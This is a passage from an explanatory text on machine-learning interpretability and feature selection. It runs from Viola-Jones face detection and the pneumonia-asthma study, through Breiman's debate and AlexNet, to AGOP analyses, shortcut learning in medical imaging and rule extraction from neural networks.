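2. Select the feature with the lowest weighted error, e.
3. Multiply the weight of every image that this feature got right by e/(1 − e), which makes the mistakes count for more in the next round.
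4. Give the feature a vote of log((1 − e)/e) in the final decision.

If the best feature has an error of 0.2, the images it classified correctly keep a quarter of their weight. Their total weight falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the same as that of the images it got wrong. This feature would do no better than chance in the next round, so AdaBoost has to select one that helps with the remaining mistakes. A window is classified as a face if the features that vote for it have at least half of the total voting weight.

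The first feature it selected compares the eye region with the upper cheeks, and the second compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose. The eyes are usually darker than both. No one had programmed it to look for eyes or noses, but a person who sees the rectangles drawn on a face immediately understands why they work.

Features selected later were much weaker, with error rates between 0.4 and 0.5, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for the early ones. A detector with 200 features found 95% of faces but raised a false alarm in one of every 14,084 windows, which is too many when a single photograph contains hundreds of thousands of windows. The final detector therefore had 6,061 features, divided into 38 stages. A window had to pass each stage to reach the next, and most failed at the first stage, which had one feature, or the second, which had ten. As a result, the detector computed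 an average of ten features per window and processed a small picture in about 0.07 seconds, roughly 15 times faster than a leading detector that used neural networks.

The Viola-Jones detector was about as accurate as the rival neural networks. On 130 test images containing 507 faces, it found 76.1% of the faces when allowed ten false alarms, while the neural networks found 83.2%. With 167 false alarms allowed, it found 93.9% and the neural networks found 90.1%.

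Most of the detector's rejections have a short explanation, such as "the eye region is not darker than the cheeks". Explaining why it accepted a window requires going through all 38 stages and thousands of rectangles, most of which mean little on their own. Anyone can still print the complete list and draw each item on a face, which was not possible for the features inside the rival networks. But Viola and Jones had selected features for speed, and the readability of those at the top of the list was a welcome side effect.

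### The pneumonia study

A medical project from the mid-1990s, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), shows how a readable model can be useful. The project aimed to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home.

The team trained several kinds of model on past patients and compared them by AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset the neural networks reached 0.86 and logistic regression, a linear model that outputs probabilities, reached 0.77. On another the gap was only about 0.02. The networks were still the most accurate models and the obvious candidates for a clinical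 trial.

One of the weaker models learned rules in plain form, including a rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, but when the team asked them about the rule, they said it probably reflected a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatics with pneumonia, often straight into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that asthmatics probably also notice breathing problems sooner and seek help faster.

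The rule therefore predicted correctly but was dangerous to follow, because a hospital that did so would send asthmatics home without the treatment that had kept earlier asthmatic patients alive. More accurate predictions on the old records would not have helped, because the test patients had received the same treatment as the training patients.

The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and it knew several ways to repair them, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients. But the researchers worried that they couldn't know what else needed repair. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example, since pregnant women with pneumonia may also receive more intensive care. Someone who suspects a particular feature can change it in the patients' records and see whether the network's predictions change, but this only finds problems that someone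 has already thought of.

Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, as a negative weight. The team could see this weight and change it to zero or a positive number, so they chose logistic regression despite its lower score. A list of the networks' inputs would have included asthma without showing that it lowered the predicted risk.

### What a later model found in the same data

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with an additive model, the kind with a separate curve for each feature. They also let it include a few pairs of features that interact, each displayed as a coloured map. The data covered 14,199 patients and 46 features, and the model used 46 curves and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. They compared it with other methods on these patients and on a larger task, predicting who would return to hospital within 30 days. The AUC scores were:

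| Model | Pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The model with pairs was the best of these on pneumonia and almost tied with boosted trees on the other task. It found the asthma pattern again, along with two that the team had missed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. Caruana's 2017 account mentions heart disease alongside chest pain. As with asthma, the likely reason is that these patients get care earlier and get more of it. The old rule learner had found neither pattern, so reading one model had not been enough to show everything that another might have learned from the data.

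The curves also showed oddities in the records. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, because hospitals had entered zero when the rate was normal or nobody had measured it, so no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Risk by age was flat until about 50, then rose, with small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but they can't rule out that the second jump is an accident of the model.

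They caution that none of these curves shows a cause. Like the vaccination weight in Lipton's flu example, each curve depends on which other features the model includes. This is also a reason not to fix the asthma problem by deleting the asthma column. A retrained model could shift part of the pattern to another feature in the records, such as wheezing, where a reader would be less likely to recognise it. Caruana recommends keeping such features and editing their curves. Whether the curves need editing depends on how the model will be used. An insurer forecasting costs under current treatment should leave the asthma effect as it is.

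Caruana and colleagues' model for predicting returns to hospital had 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms, too many to study one by one, so they listed the six largest terms for individual patients. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top four were the number of hospital stays ever, in the last 12 months, in the last six months and in the last three months. Because a stay in the last month counts in all four, the sum of these terms is meaningful, but how the model divides it among them is partly arbitrary.

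### When several lists are equally good

The same overlap makes selection unstable. If two features carry nearly the same information, a model needs only one, and chance variation in the data determines which. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, discusses a study of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 measurements each. An earlier analysis had selected four measurements as important. The statisticians Diaconis and Efron repeated a similar selection on 500 random resamples of the same patients, and none of the four was selected in more than 60% of them. They concluded that no one should take the original list too seriously.

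Breiman found a likely cause in the high correlation between measurements 12 and 17, either of which could provide most of the model's predictive power. When one was in the model, the other added little, so each was selected in only some of the resamples. In the ten lists that Diaconis and Efron published, one or the other appeared seven times. The lists differed more in which measurements they named than in the information those measurements carried, but a doctor who read only one list would have concluded that one measurement mattered and the other did not.

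With more features, the number of rival lists grows quickly. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five features out of 30, and Breiman points out that many of them usually give errors within 1% of the best. Removing a random 2% or 3% of the examples could also give him a very different tree with almost the same error. He found similar variation when he trained a small neural network 100 times on data with three inputs, starting from different random weights each time. The network reached 32 distinct solutions of about equal accuracy.

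Guyon and Elisseeff suggest a partial remedy, which is to repeat the selection on many resamples and record how often each feature appears. The lasso also helps, because it shrinks weights gradually instead of adding or dropping features outright, which makes it less sensitive to small changes than best-subset selection. But Zou, in *Regularization and Variable Selection via the Elastic Net*, notes that the lasso may also do poorly when features are highly correlated. A list of selected features accurately describes one trained model but is much weaker evidence about the data.

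### Lists of features that have no names

For images, even a stable list of selected features might explain little. By the 2000s, most vision systems converted pictures into descriptors, which are rows of numbers computed by a fixed procedure. The histogram of oriented gradients, popular for finding pedestrians from 2005 onwards, turned a window of 64 by 128 pixels into 3,780 numbers. Each number gave the strength of edges in one direction in one small patch, relative to the surrounding patches. Every number had an exact definition, but a list of the 500 most useful would mean little to a reader. Pipelines built on such descriptors led image recognition until a deep network beat them in 2012.

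Kernel machines went further in the same direction. The best known, the support vector machine, looks for a flat boundary that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. When no such boundary exists, it adds features by multiplying the inputs together. Breiman notes that products of up to four inputs turn 30 inputs into about 40,000 features. For handwritten digits of 16 by 16 pixels, the same products give about 186 million features. The method never has to compute them individually, because a formula called a kernel compares two examples as if it had. Guyon and Elisseeff say that selecting among these implicit features may improve accuracy but does not help anyone interpret the result.

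Random forests, which Breiman developed, are hard to understand even when every input has a name. A forest contains perhaps 100 decision trees. Each tree trains on a random resample of the data and considers only a few randomly chosen features at each split. The trees then vote on the answer. A person can follow any one tree but can't hold 100 in mind or see what their votes have in common. A forest can be much more accurate than a single tree. In recognising printed letters, the error rate was 12.4% for a single tree and 3.4% for a forest, though on a diabetes dataset it fell only from 25.3% to 24.2%.

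Random forests and kernel machines have no layers of neurons, and programmers often gave them features that people had defined and selected. A model can therefore be a black box without learning its own features, because it combines its inputs in too many ways for a person to follow.

### Breiman's argument and the replies

Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. Such comparisons led to the "Occam dilemma", which is that the most accurate predictors are generally not simple. The name refers to the principle that simpler explanations are better. Breiman recommended pursuing accuracy first, then trying to understand the model.

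Breiman argued that we can learn about the world from a model only to the extent that the model matches it. If its predictions are poor, its weights don't describe the world, however easy they are to read. Readers should therefore want "not interpretability, but accurate information", and a black box could supply it. To measure how much a feature matters in a random forest, Breiman shuffled that feature's values among patients and recorded how much the errors increased.

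The hepatitis data was the main example. Guessing that every patient survived would be wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression with all 19 measurements was wrong 17.4% of the time, and its largest standardised weights were on measurements 7 and 11. A forest was wrong only 12.3% of the time, and shuffling identified measurements 12 and 17 as the most important. Logistic regression was easier to read, but its weights highlighted the wrong measurements. Using only 7 and 11, it was wrong 22.9% of the time, worse than guessing that every patient survived, whereas a forest using either 12 or 17 alone was wrong 14.3% of the time.

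This is good evidence that readers shouldn't trust the weights of an inaccurate model, but weaker evidence that accuracy requires a black box. Logistic regression on measurement 12 alone is easy to read, and it was wrong 15.7% of the time, less often than the version with all 19 measurements. The forest did better by the equivalent of about five patients out of 155.

Several leading statisticians objected. David Cox replied that Breiman started from data, whereas Cox preferred to start from a question or a scientific hypothesis. Bradley Efron answered that "the whole point of science is to open up black boxes", a line quoted in a later memoir, *Remembering Leo Breiman*. In *Comments on Leo Breiman's paper*, Bradic and Zhu (2021) describe the general reaction as some optimism, some scepticism and "plenty of disbelief". They think deep learning has brought statistics back to the same crossroads.

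Later critics accepted Breiman's observations but not the priority he gave to prediction. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, argues that prediction is one part of science and that Breiman mistook it for the whole. Judea Pearl (2020), in *Causally Colored Reflections*, recalls that he read the paper as an attempt to separate models that describe data from models of the process that generates them, and that he was unhappy with its emphasis on prediction. The asthma rule shows why that distinction matters. A model could have predicted deaths in the hospital records perfectly and still have given harmful advice about whom to admit, because admission had helped produce those records. Breiman's shuffling test alone would not have revealed this problem. It measures how much a feature matters but not whether it raises or lowers the predicted risk, so asthma could have ranked high and looked like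 the risk factor that doctors expected.

The additive models bear on the Occam dilemma because they were more accurate than a random forest on both hospital tasks. Rudin later used results like these to make a general case against black boxes. But the results come from tables whose columns people had already made meaningful, and they don't show that a readable model could do as well on raw images or sound.

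### Tables in 2025

Breiman's ranking of methods held up better for tables than for images. For about two decades, the methods that usually performed best on tabular data were boosted trees, which add up hundreds of small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. They need little manual feature selection, because trees ignore most of the useless columns, and they are about as hard to interpret as a random forest.

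Erickson, Purucker and colleagues found in *TabArena* (2025), a continuously updated benchmark, that boosted trees were still strong but that deep learning now matched them when it had enough computing time and could combine several networks. Linear models came near the bottom. On smaller tables, the best results came from foundation models, which are networks trained once on a huge collection of data and then applied to new tasks.

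The best known of these is TabPFN. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), by Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, describes its second version, which they trained on millions of artificial tables. A user gives the network a table of past cases along with the new cases, and it makes predictions without further training. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it beat all earlier methods. In 2.8 seconds, it did better at classification than a combination of the strongest competing methods tuned for four hours. *TabPFN-2.5*, released in November 2025, was designed for larger tables, with up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns.

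Many tabular datasets no longer need a selection stage for accuracy, though it can still reduce the cost of collecting data. The additive models remain in use where people need to check or edit what a model has learned. Caruana and colleagues trained theirs on 9,847 patients, few enough to fit within even TabPFN's earlier limit. A hospital that used TabPFN instead would know all 46 inputs by name, but it would have no asthma curve to inspect or redraw.

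## From 2012: training replaces the selection stage

Unlike a hospital's table, a photograph has no named columns, only pixels, so knowing that a model used pixel 4,017 explains little about its output. In 2012, a deep network beat the best hand-built pipelines by a wide margin in a contest based on ImageNet, a collection of hand-labelled photographs.

### The 2012 contest

Teams trained their systems on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and the organisers scored every system on the same unseen pictures. Each picture had only one label, even if it showed both a strawberry and an apple, so a system could make five guesses and was wrong only if none matched the label. The share of pictures it got wrong is called the top-5 error.

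In the official results from ImageNet (2012), the winning network, now known as AlexNet, had a top-5 error of 16.4% when it trained only on the supplied pictures and 15.3% with extra ones. The best hand-built pipeline, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%. Pipelines from three other groups came next, with 27.0% to 29.6%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error in 2010 as 28.2%, so two years of work on pipelines had lowered the error by about two percentage points, and the network lowered it by about ten more. The organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), calls 2012 "a turning point". Deep networks brought the error down to 3.57% by 2015, compared with about 5% for a trained person, and to 2.25% by 2017, when the organisers retired this part of the contest.

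### From pixels to label in the two systems

Gunji, Higuchi and colleagues (2012), in *Scalable Multiclass Object Categorization with Fisher Based Features*, describe the Tokyo pipeline. It had four steps:

1. Cover the picture with small patches of five sizes and compute four descriptors for each patch. SIFT records the directions of edges, C-SIFT does the same with colour, LBP compares each pixel's brightness with its neighbours' to capture texture, and GIST summarises the coarse layout. A standard compression shortens each descriptor to 64 numbers.
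2. Compare the patches with 256 typical kinds of patch. For each kind and each of the 64 numbers, record how far the picture's patches differ from the typical ones in average and in spread. Do this for eight regions of the picture (the whole, four quarters and three strips). The result, a Fisher vector, has 2 × 64 × 256 × 8 = 262,144 numbers for each descriptor.
3. For each descriptor, score all 1,000 categories with a linear model.
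4. Add up the four sets of scores, with a weight for each descriptor.

AlexNet, introduced by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, took the raw red, green and blue values of the pixels as input. It had five convolutional layers, each of which applied small sets of weights, called filters, at every position in the picture. After some of these layers, a pooling step kept only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Three ordinary layers followed, and the last one produced a score for each category. Backpropagation adjusted all 60 million of the network's weights together for about a week on two graphics processors.

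| Step | Tokyo pipeline | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Measure small patches | Four formulas that people wrote | 96 filters that the network learned |
| Summarise the picture | 262,144 numbers per descriptor, by a fixed formula | Six more learned layers, ending in 4,096 numbers |
| Score the categories | Weighted sums of those numbers | Weighted sums of those 4,096 numbers |
| What the labels influenced | The weights in the last two steps | Every weight in the network |

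An engineer could print every number in either system. In the Tokyo pipeline, each number also had a definition before training began. The engineer could explain that a SIFT number measured the strength of edges in a certain direction, or remove SIFT and retrain the rest. Gunji and colleagues tried different combinations of the four descriptors and found that combining them lowered the error.

The definitions become less useful in the second step, where a typical one is "how much patches of kind 112 vary in their 30th number, in the lower left quarter". The pipeline then had a separate weight for each of these numbers in each category. That is about a billion weights for the four descriptors, 17 times as many as AlexNet had in total.

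In AlexNet, an engineer can display the first-layer filters as tiny pictures, and many are recognisable as edges or patches of colour. No one decided what the neurons in later layers should detect, so an engineer who switches off one of the 4,096 neurons in the last hidden layer doesn't know beforehand what the network will lose.

Neither system had a selection stage that shortened the list of candidates, and both ended with a linear model. In 2012 the field gave up features that people had defined, rather than a readable model, since the Tokyo pipeline was already hard to read. The two approaches can even share a structure. *Deep Fisher Kernels* treats a Fisher-vector pipeline as a feed-forward network. It keeps the pipeline's formulas but trains the numbers inside them along with the classifier, so the labels shape the features too. This made the pipeline significantly more accurate.

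### A comparison from 2025

Sen, Maiti and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Engineering is Not Dead*, compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories such as frogs and trucks. They computed 1,281 features for each picture:

- 633 measures of how irregular the brightness is along a row, column, diagonal or patch
- 432 edge directions from histograms of oriented gradients
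- 186 correlations between neighbouring rows or columns
- 30 measures of texture

A support vector machine with these features got 64.81% of new pictures right, while MobileNetV2, a small deep network, got 92.43%. The network had an advantage because it had already trained on ImageNet. Sen and colleagues also cite an older single-layer system that got 79.6% with 4,000 features it had learned by grouping similar patches. That would close about half of the gap without a deep network, although the systems differ in other ways. On small grey pictures of clothing, hand-built features did nearly as well as networks, with 91.23% against 93% to 94%.

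Sen and colleagues argue that their features let people "directly identify what image properties the classifier relies upon". People can delete a group of features and measure how far accuracy drops. On the clothing pictures, it fell to 89.90% without the irregularity and correlation features. But the support vector machine compared pictures with a kernel that used all the features at once, so it had no separate weight for each one. People still need experiments to find out which of the named features it relied on.

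### What training does instead of selection

Suppose a bank's file contains income twice, in columns x1 and x2, and a linear model is trained to output that income. The model's output is w1x1 + w2x2, and both weights start at zero. At each step, gradient descent, the training method from the backpropagation example, raises each weight by the product of the step size, the shortfall in the output and that weight's input. The two inputs are identical, so both weights always rise by the same amount.

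For an income of 1 and a step size of 0.1, the first output is 0 and the shortfall is 1, so each weight rises to 0.1. The next output is 0.2 and the shortfall is 0.8, so each weight rises to 0.18. The next step brings both weights to 0.244, and they keep approaching 0.5. If an engineer instead sets a selection stage to keep one column, it outputs that column's name, and the model gives the column a weight of 1. Both models make the same predictions, but only the second comes with a list of the selected columns.

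With a thousand copies of the column, each would end up with a weight of 0.001, and a reader looking for large weights would find none. The split also depends on the starting weights. If w1 starts at 0.3 and w2 at −0.1, they finish at 0.7 and 0.3, because training raises both by the same amount. Deleting x2 from the trained model with equal weights halves its output, even though x1 contains all the information and a model retrained on x1 alone would perform just as well.

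Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are nearly identical, so a network can spread the influence of a single property across many inputs. It can also spread that influence across neurons, because several may learn to detect much the same thing and the next layer can use all of them. AlexNet's training encouraged this through dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step so that the network can't depend too much on any one of them. Ordinary training doesn't name the properties a network learns or force any weight to exactly zero. When it ends, the influence of a single property may be spread over thousands of weights.

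### Networks still favour some inputs

This doesn't mean that every input ends up equally important. One way to measure the differences is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. The gradient of a model at one example lists how fast the output would change with a small change in each input. Multiplying every entry of that list by every other entry, and by itself, gives a square table called the outer product. The AGOP is the average of these tables over the training examples:

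AGOP = (1/n) × Σ ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

If a model with inputs x1, x2 and x3 computes 3x1 + x2, its gradient is always (3, 1, 0). The diagonal of its AGOP is 9, 1 and 0, which ranks the inputs by how strongly the output responds to them. The off-diagonal entry for x1 and x2 is 3.

The AGOP squares gradients before averaging them, so gradients of opposite sign do not cancel. In the XOR network, the gradient is (1, 1) in one region and (−1, −1) in the next. Averaging these directly would give zero and suggest that neither input matters. Both have the same outer product, with 1 in every position, so the AGOP shows that both inputs matter. However, the plain sum x1 + x2 has the same AGOP, so the AGOP cannot show that the inputs interact.

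Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, used the AGOP to predict what each layer learns. A later version appeared in *Science* in 2024. They described a layer with weights W by the table WᵀW. In the first layer, each diagonal entry of this table is the sum of the squared weights leaving one input. They proposed that, after training, WᵀW is proportional to the AGOP taken with respect to that layer's inputs, and called this the Neural Feature Ansatz (an ansatz is an assumed form that still needs justification). If it holds, training gives larger weights to whatever the output responds to most, which is a gradual kind of selection.

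Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tasks with tabular data. The median correlation between the two tables was above 0.85. On four tasks with photographs of faces, such as detecting a necktie or a smile, the correlation for the first layer was at least 0.97. They also trained two networks to detect glasses, one with its first layer frozen at its random starting weights. Both fitted the training pictures equally well, but the network that could change its first layer made far fewer errors on new pictures, and its largest weights formed the shape of a pair of glasses.

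They also used the learned weights as a selection stage. In several of the face tasks, they kept only the 2% of pixel values with the largest first-layer weights, 553 in all, and trained a new network on those. The new network was more accurate than one trained on the whole picture.

The same calculation works for models with no neurons, so whatever the AGOP captures is not unique to deep networks. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a kernel machine, computed its AGOP, rescaled the inputs accordingly and retrained it, repeating this several times. In a later test on 120 tabular datasets, this procedure raised average accuracy from 83.71% to 85.10%.

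### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Mikhail Belkin, who helped develop the proposal, says in UC San Diego's *How do neural networks learn?* that it explains "at least some" of how networks pay attention selectively. Later work, some of it co-authored by Belkin, has found several limits to the proposal.

Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved a version of the proposal for networks with only linear layers, under certain conditions on training. With L layers, WᵀW equals the AGOP raised to the power 1/L. For non-linear networks they found a small counterexample, ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2). Each input has its own neuron, so WᵀW has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. But when both inputs are positive, the output depends on both, so the AGOP has 0.25 in its off-diagonal entries and 0.5 on the diagonal. No power of the AGOP is proportional to WᵀW.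 Adding a third neuron that takes both inputs but has an outgoing weight of zero would make the two matrices proportional without changing the output.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, call the original proposal "an educated guess". They start instead from weight decay, the small, constant shrinking of weights that Rumelhart and colleagues also used. Once training has settled, this shrinking must exactly cancel the weight changes caused by the remaining errors, which gives an exact formula for WᵀW. The formula generally matched trained image networks better than the AGOP did, but only near the end of training.

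They also built a case where the AGOP fails almost completely. The correct output is 0.02x1x2 + x3x4, and nearly all the examples are the same input, (1, 1, 0, 0), with only about one in 100,000 that differs. At that input, the output responds slightly to x1 and x2 and not at all to x3 and x4, so the AGOP is concentrated on the first two. The network still needs larger weights for x3 and x4, because the coefficient of x3x4 is fifty times that of x1x2. The similarity between the AGOP and WᵀW was below 0.068, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A feature that is decisive in rare cases can have little effect on an average over examples, and in medicine those cases may matter most.

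The relevant features can also vary from one group of examples to another. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) studied this using synthetic data with 25 groups, each with a different input that determined the answer. A single average over all the data spreads its weight over all 25 inputs, although only one matters for any given example. The networks learned the groups without being given them, and many neurons specialised in one group and its input. With standard ReLU neurons, about 16% of the active neurons specialised in this way, compared with none when the weights pointed in random directions. The kernel machine that relied on one overall AGOP kept up with the networks for one or two groups but fell behind as the number of groups grew.

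Other results from 2026 point the same way:

- *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) compared how much of each table lay in the directions that mattered for the task. The share was 83% to 90% for the AGOP but only 29% to 50% for the weights, which rules out simple proportionality in those networks. The test did not cover versions that use a power of the AGOP.
- *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) used the diagonal to mark the important parts of pictures. It was the best method on one artificial task and failed on another, where averaging over all positions blurred the map.
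- *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that networks with quite different hidden neurons can have exactly the same AGOP.

Strong evidence shows that networks favour some inputs, and the AGOP is often a good guide to which ones. But it ranks inputs or combinations of them and does not show what the hidden neurons compute. Pixel positions are informative in the face photographs because the eyes are always in roughly the same place, but they are much less informative when a dog can appear anywhere in the picture.

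### What successive layers respond to

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, looked directly at the hidden neurons of a network much like AlexNet. For each filter they studied, they found the nine pictures that activated it most strongly, then ran the layers approximately in reverse to see which pixels were responsible.

The second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and the third to textures such as mesh, and to printed text. The fourth responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs in different poses. No one had specified any of these features. The nine pictures that most strongly activated one fifth-layer filter seemed to have little in common, but the reversed signal showed that the filter was responding to the grass in the background.

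The pictures showed that AlexNet's first layer missed some of the detail between very fine and very coarse patterns. Zeiler and Fergus changed the size and spacing of its filters, and the top-5 error of a single network fell from about 18% to 16.5%. However, the pictures are an incomplete list of features. A person has to name each feature after training, and the nine strongest responses reveal little about the weaker ones, which matters for neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

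### Language models start from word pieces

In an older text pipeline, such as a spam filter, each feature might be the number of times one word appeared. A linear model had one weight per word, so an engineer could see that "winner" counted towards spam and remove that feature.

A language model starts from text split into pieces. A program chooses the pieces by counting which sequences of characters occur most often, so they can be whole words, endings or fragments with no meaning of their own. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 50,257 pieces. Its smallest version replaced each piece with a row of 768 learned numbers, or about 39 million numbers in all. Nobody assigned a meaning to any of the 768 columns.

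People still built into AlexNet the assumption that nearby pixels belong together, and they supplied its 1,000 categories. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text, so its outputs are word pieces, and nobody names a category or a useful property beforehand. If a prediction depends on whether a sentence is negative, who "she" refers to or which language the text is in, the model has to compute that itself. Removing the piece "not" from the vocabulary wouldn't remove negation, because the model could process the word as three separate letters or detect negation from words such as "never" and "without".

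### Shortcuts

Without a list of the features a network uses, people may not notice when it uses the wrong ones. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data for a reason unrelated to the task. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found one in a network that detected lipstick in photographs with 90.79% accuracy. Its AGOP was concentrated on the eyes. When they replaced everyone's lips with those of one person, accuracy fell by only 3.66 percentage points. When they replaced the eyes, it fell by 27.22 points, to slightly above chance. People who wear lipstick presumably often wear eye make-up too.

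Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a more serious case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the NIH. Anyone who knew where an X-ray came from could therefore predict pneumonia well without looking at the lungs. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

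A network trained on X-rays from both sources scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, a source it had not trained on. Other networks correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues drew new training sets from the same two sources. When both sources had the same rate, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from those sources. When one source had ten times the rate of the other, the network did better on images from the two sources but not on those from Indiana. The researchers could not establish everything the networks had used.

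The hospital was never an input variable. If it had been a column in a table, someone could have questioned it, as the doctors questioned the asthma rule, and left it out. But the network could detect the hospital from the pixels, and doing so raised its score when it was tested on new patients from the same hospitals.

In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on the deliberately absurd task of predicting from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Knee X-rays don't show whether someone avoids either, and the researchers traced the predictions to a combination of other information in the images, such as where the X-ray was taken and who the patient was. Removing one of these clues was not enough to prevent this, because the networks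 could use others.

### Hand-built pipelines learn shortcuts too

One objection is that shortcuts come from the data and affect any model that fits it. The asthma pattern appeared in logistic regression as well as in rules, and a filter would have chosen social security numbers in Kohavi and John's example. Hand-built image features don't prevent shortcuts either. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a Fisher-vector pipeline, the same general kind as the 2012 runner-up. It recognised horses partly by a written source credit that appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. When they pasted the credit onto a picture of a sports car, the pipeline classified it as a horse.

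The objection is right about where shortcuts come from, but the difference lies in how people find and remove them. The asthma pattern was visible as one named weight. The horse pipeline had exact definitions for all its features, but nobody noticed the text by reading the definitions. To find it, Lapuschkin and colleagues needed an attribution method, which computes each pixel's share in the decision after training, just as they would for a network. A list of features helps to expose a shortcut when a person can recognise the shortcut in the list.

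Defining features by hand can also prevent some shortcuts. A pipeline that measures only the lungs cannot use a metal token in the corner of an X-ray. Cropping the image would also keep the token from a network, but someone would first have to realise that the corner was a problem. Cropping would not remove clues within the lungs, such as differences in contrast between two hospitals' machines.

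## From 2013: explanations computed after training

Lapuschkin and colleagues used an attribution method to find the source credit in the horse pictures. Attributions, like other post hoc explanations, are attempts to recover after training the list of features that a selection stage would have produced beforehand. In the earliest attempts of this kind, researchers had the more ambitious goal of turning a whole network into rules.

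### Rules from networks in the 1990s

By 1995 there were enough such methods for a survey. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) warned that trained networks might never reach their full potential without some way to explain them. The survey sorted the methods by how much of the network they used, according to *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018). Decompositional methods take the network apart and derive rules from the pieces. Pedagogical methods train a readable model to imitate the network's answers, without using its internals. Eclectic methods combine the two.

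The best-known pedagogical method is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1996 in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It trains a decision tree on the network's answers instead of the correct ones. An ordinary tree runs short of examples towards the bottom, because each split divides them further. TREPAN can generate more cases that fit the branch and have the network classify them, so it considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing any split. Its tests can also take the form "at least m of these n conditions hold". The loan rule would need only two tests: whether income is high, and whether at least one of "no debt" and "guarantor" is true.

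Craven and Shavlik tried it on four tasks, using networks with at most one hidden layer of 40 neurons. C4.5 is the ordinary tree-building program that Kohavi and John used.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN's agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Gene promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
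| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

Extracting trees worked as a way to get a good, readable model, because the extracted trees were small and more accurate than trees grown directly from the data. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees had 10 tests on average, compared with 155 for C4.5's.

The tree is weaker as an explanation of the network. On the promoter task, it disagreed with the network in one case out of seven, so its reasons in those cases cannot be the network's. Even where the two agree, their reasons may differ, as in Rudin's example of an imitation that uses race to reproduce the predictions of a model that doesn't. TREPAN also generates each feature of its invented cases independently, so some cases combine values that no real patient has. The tree's tests refer to input variables, so a tree for photographs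 would test individual pixels. Later researchers mostly stopped trying to explain the whole network at once and explained individual predictions instead.

### Gradients as pictures

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with linear models, whose weights show how much each pixel matters. A deep network has no such weights for its pixels, but close to any one picture it behaves almost like a linear model whose weights are the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels. They computed this gradient in a single backward pass by extending backpropagation to the pixels. For each pixel, they took the largest absolute gradient among its three colour channels, and they displayed the results as a picture called a saliency map.

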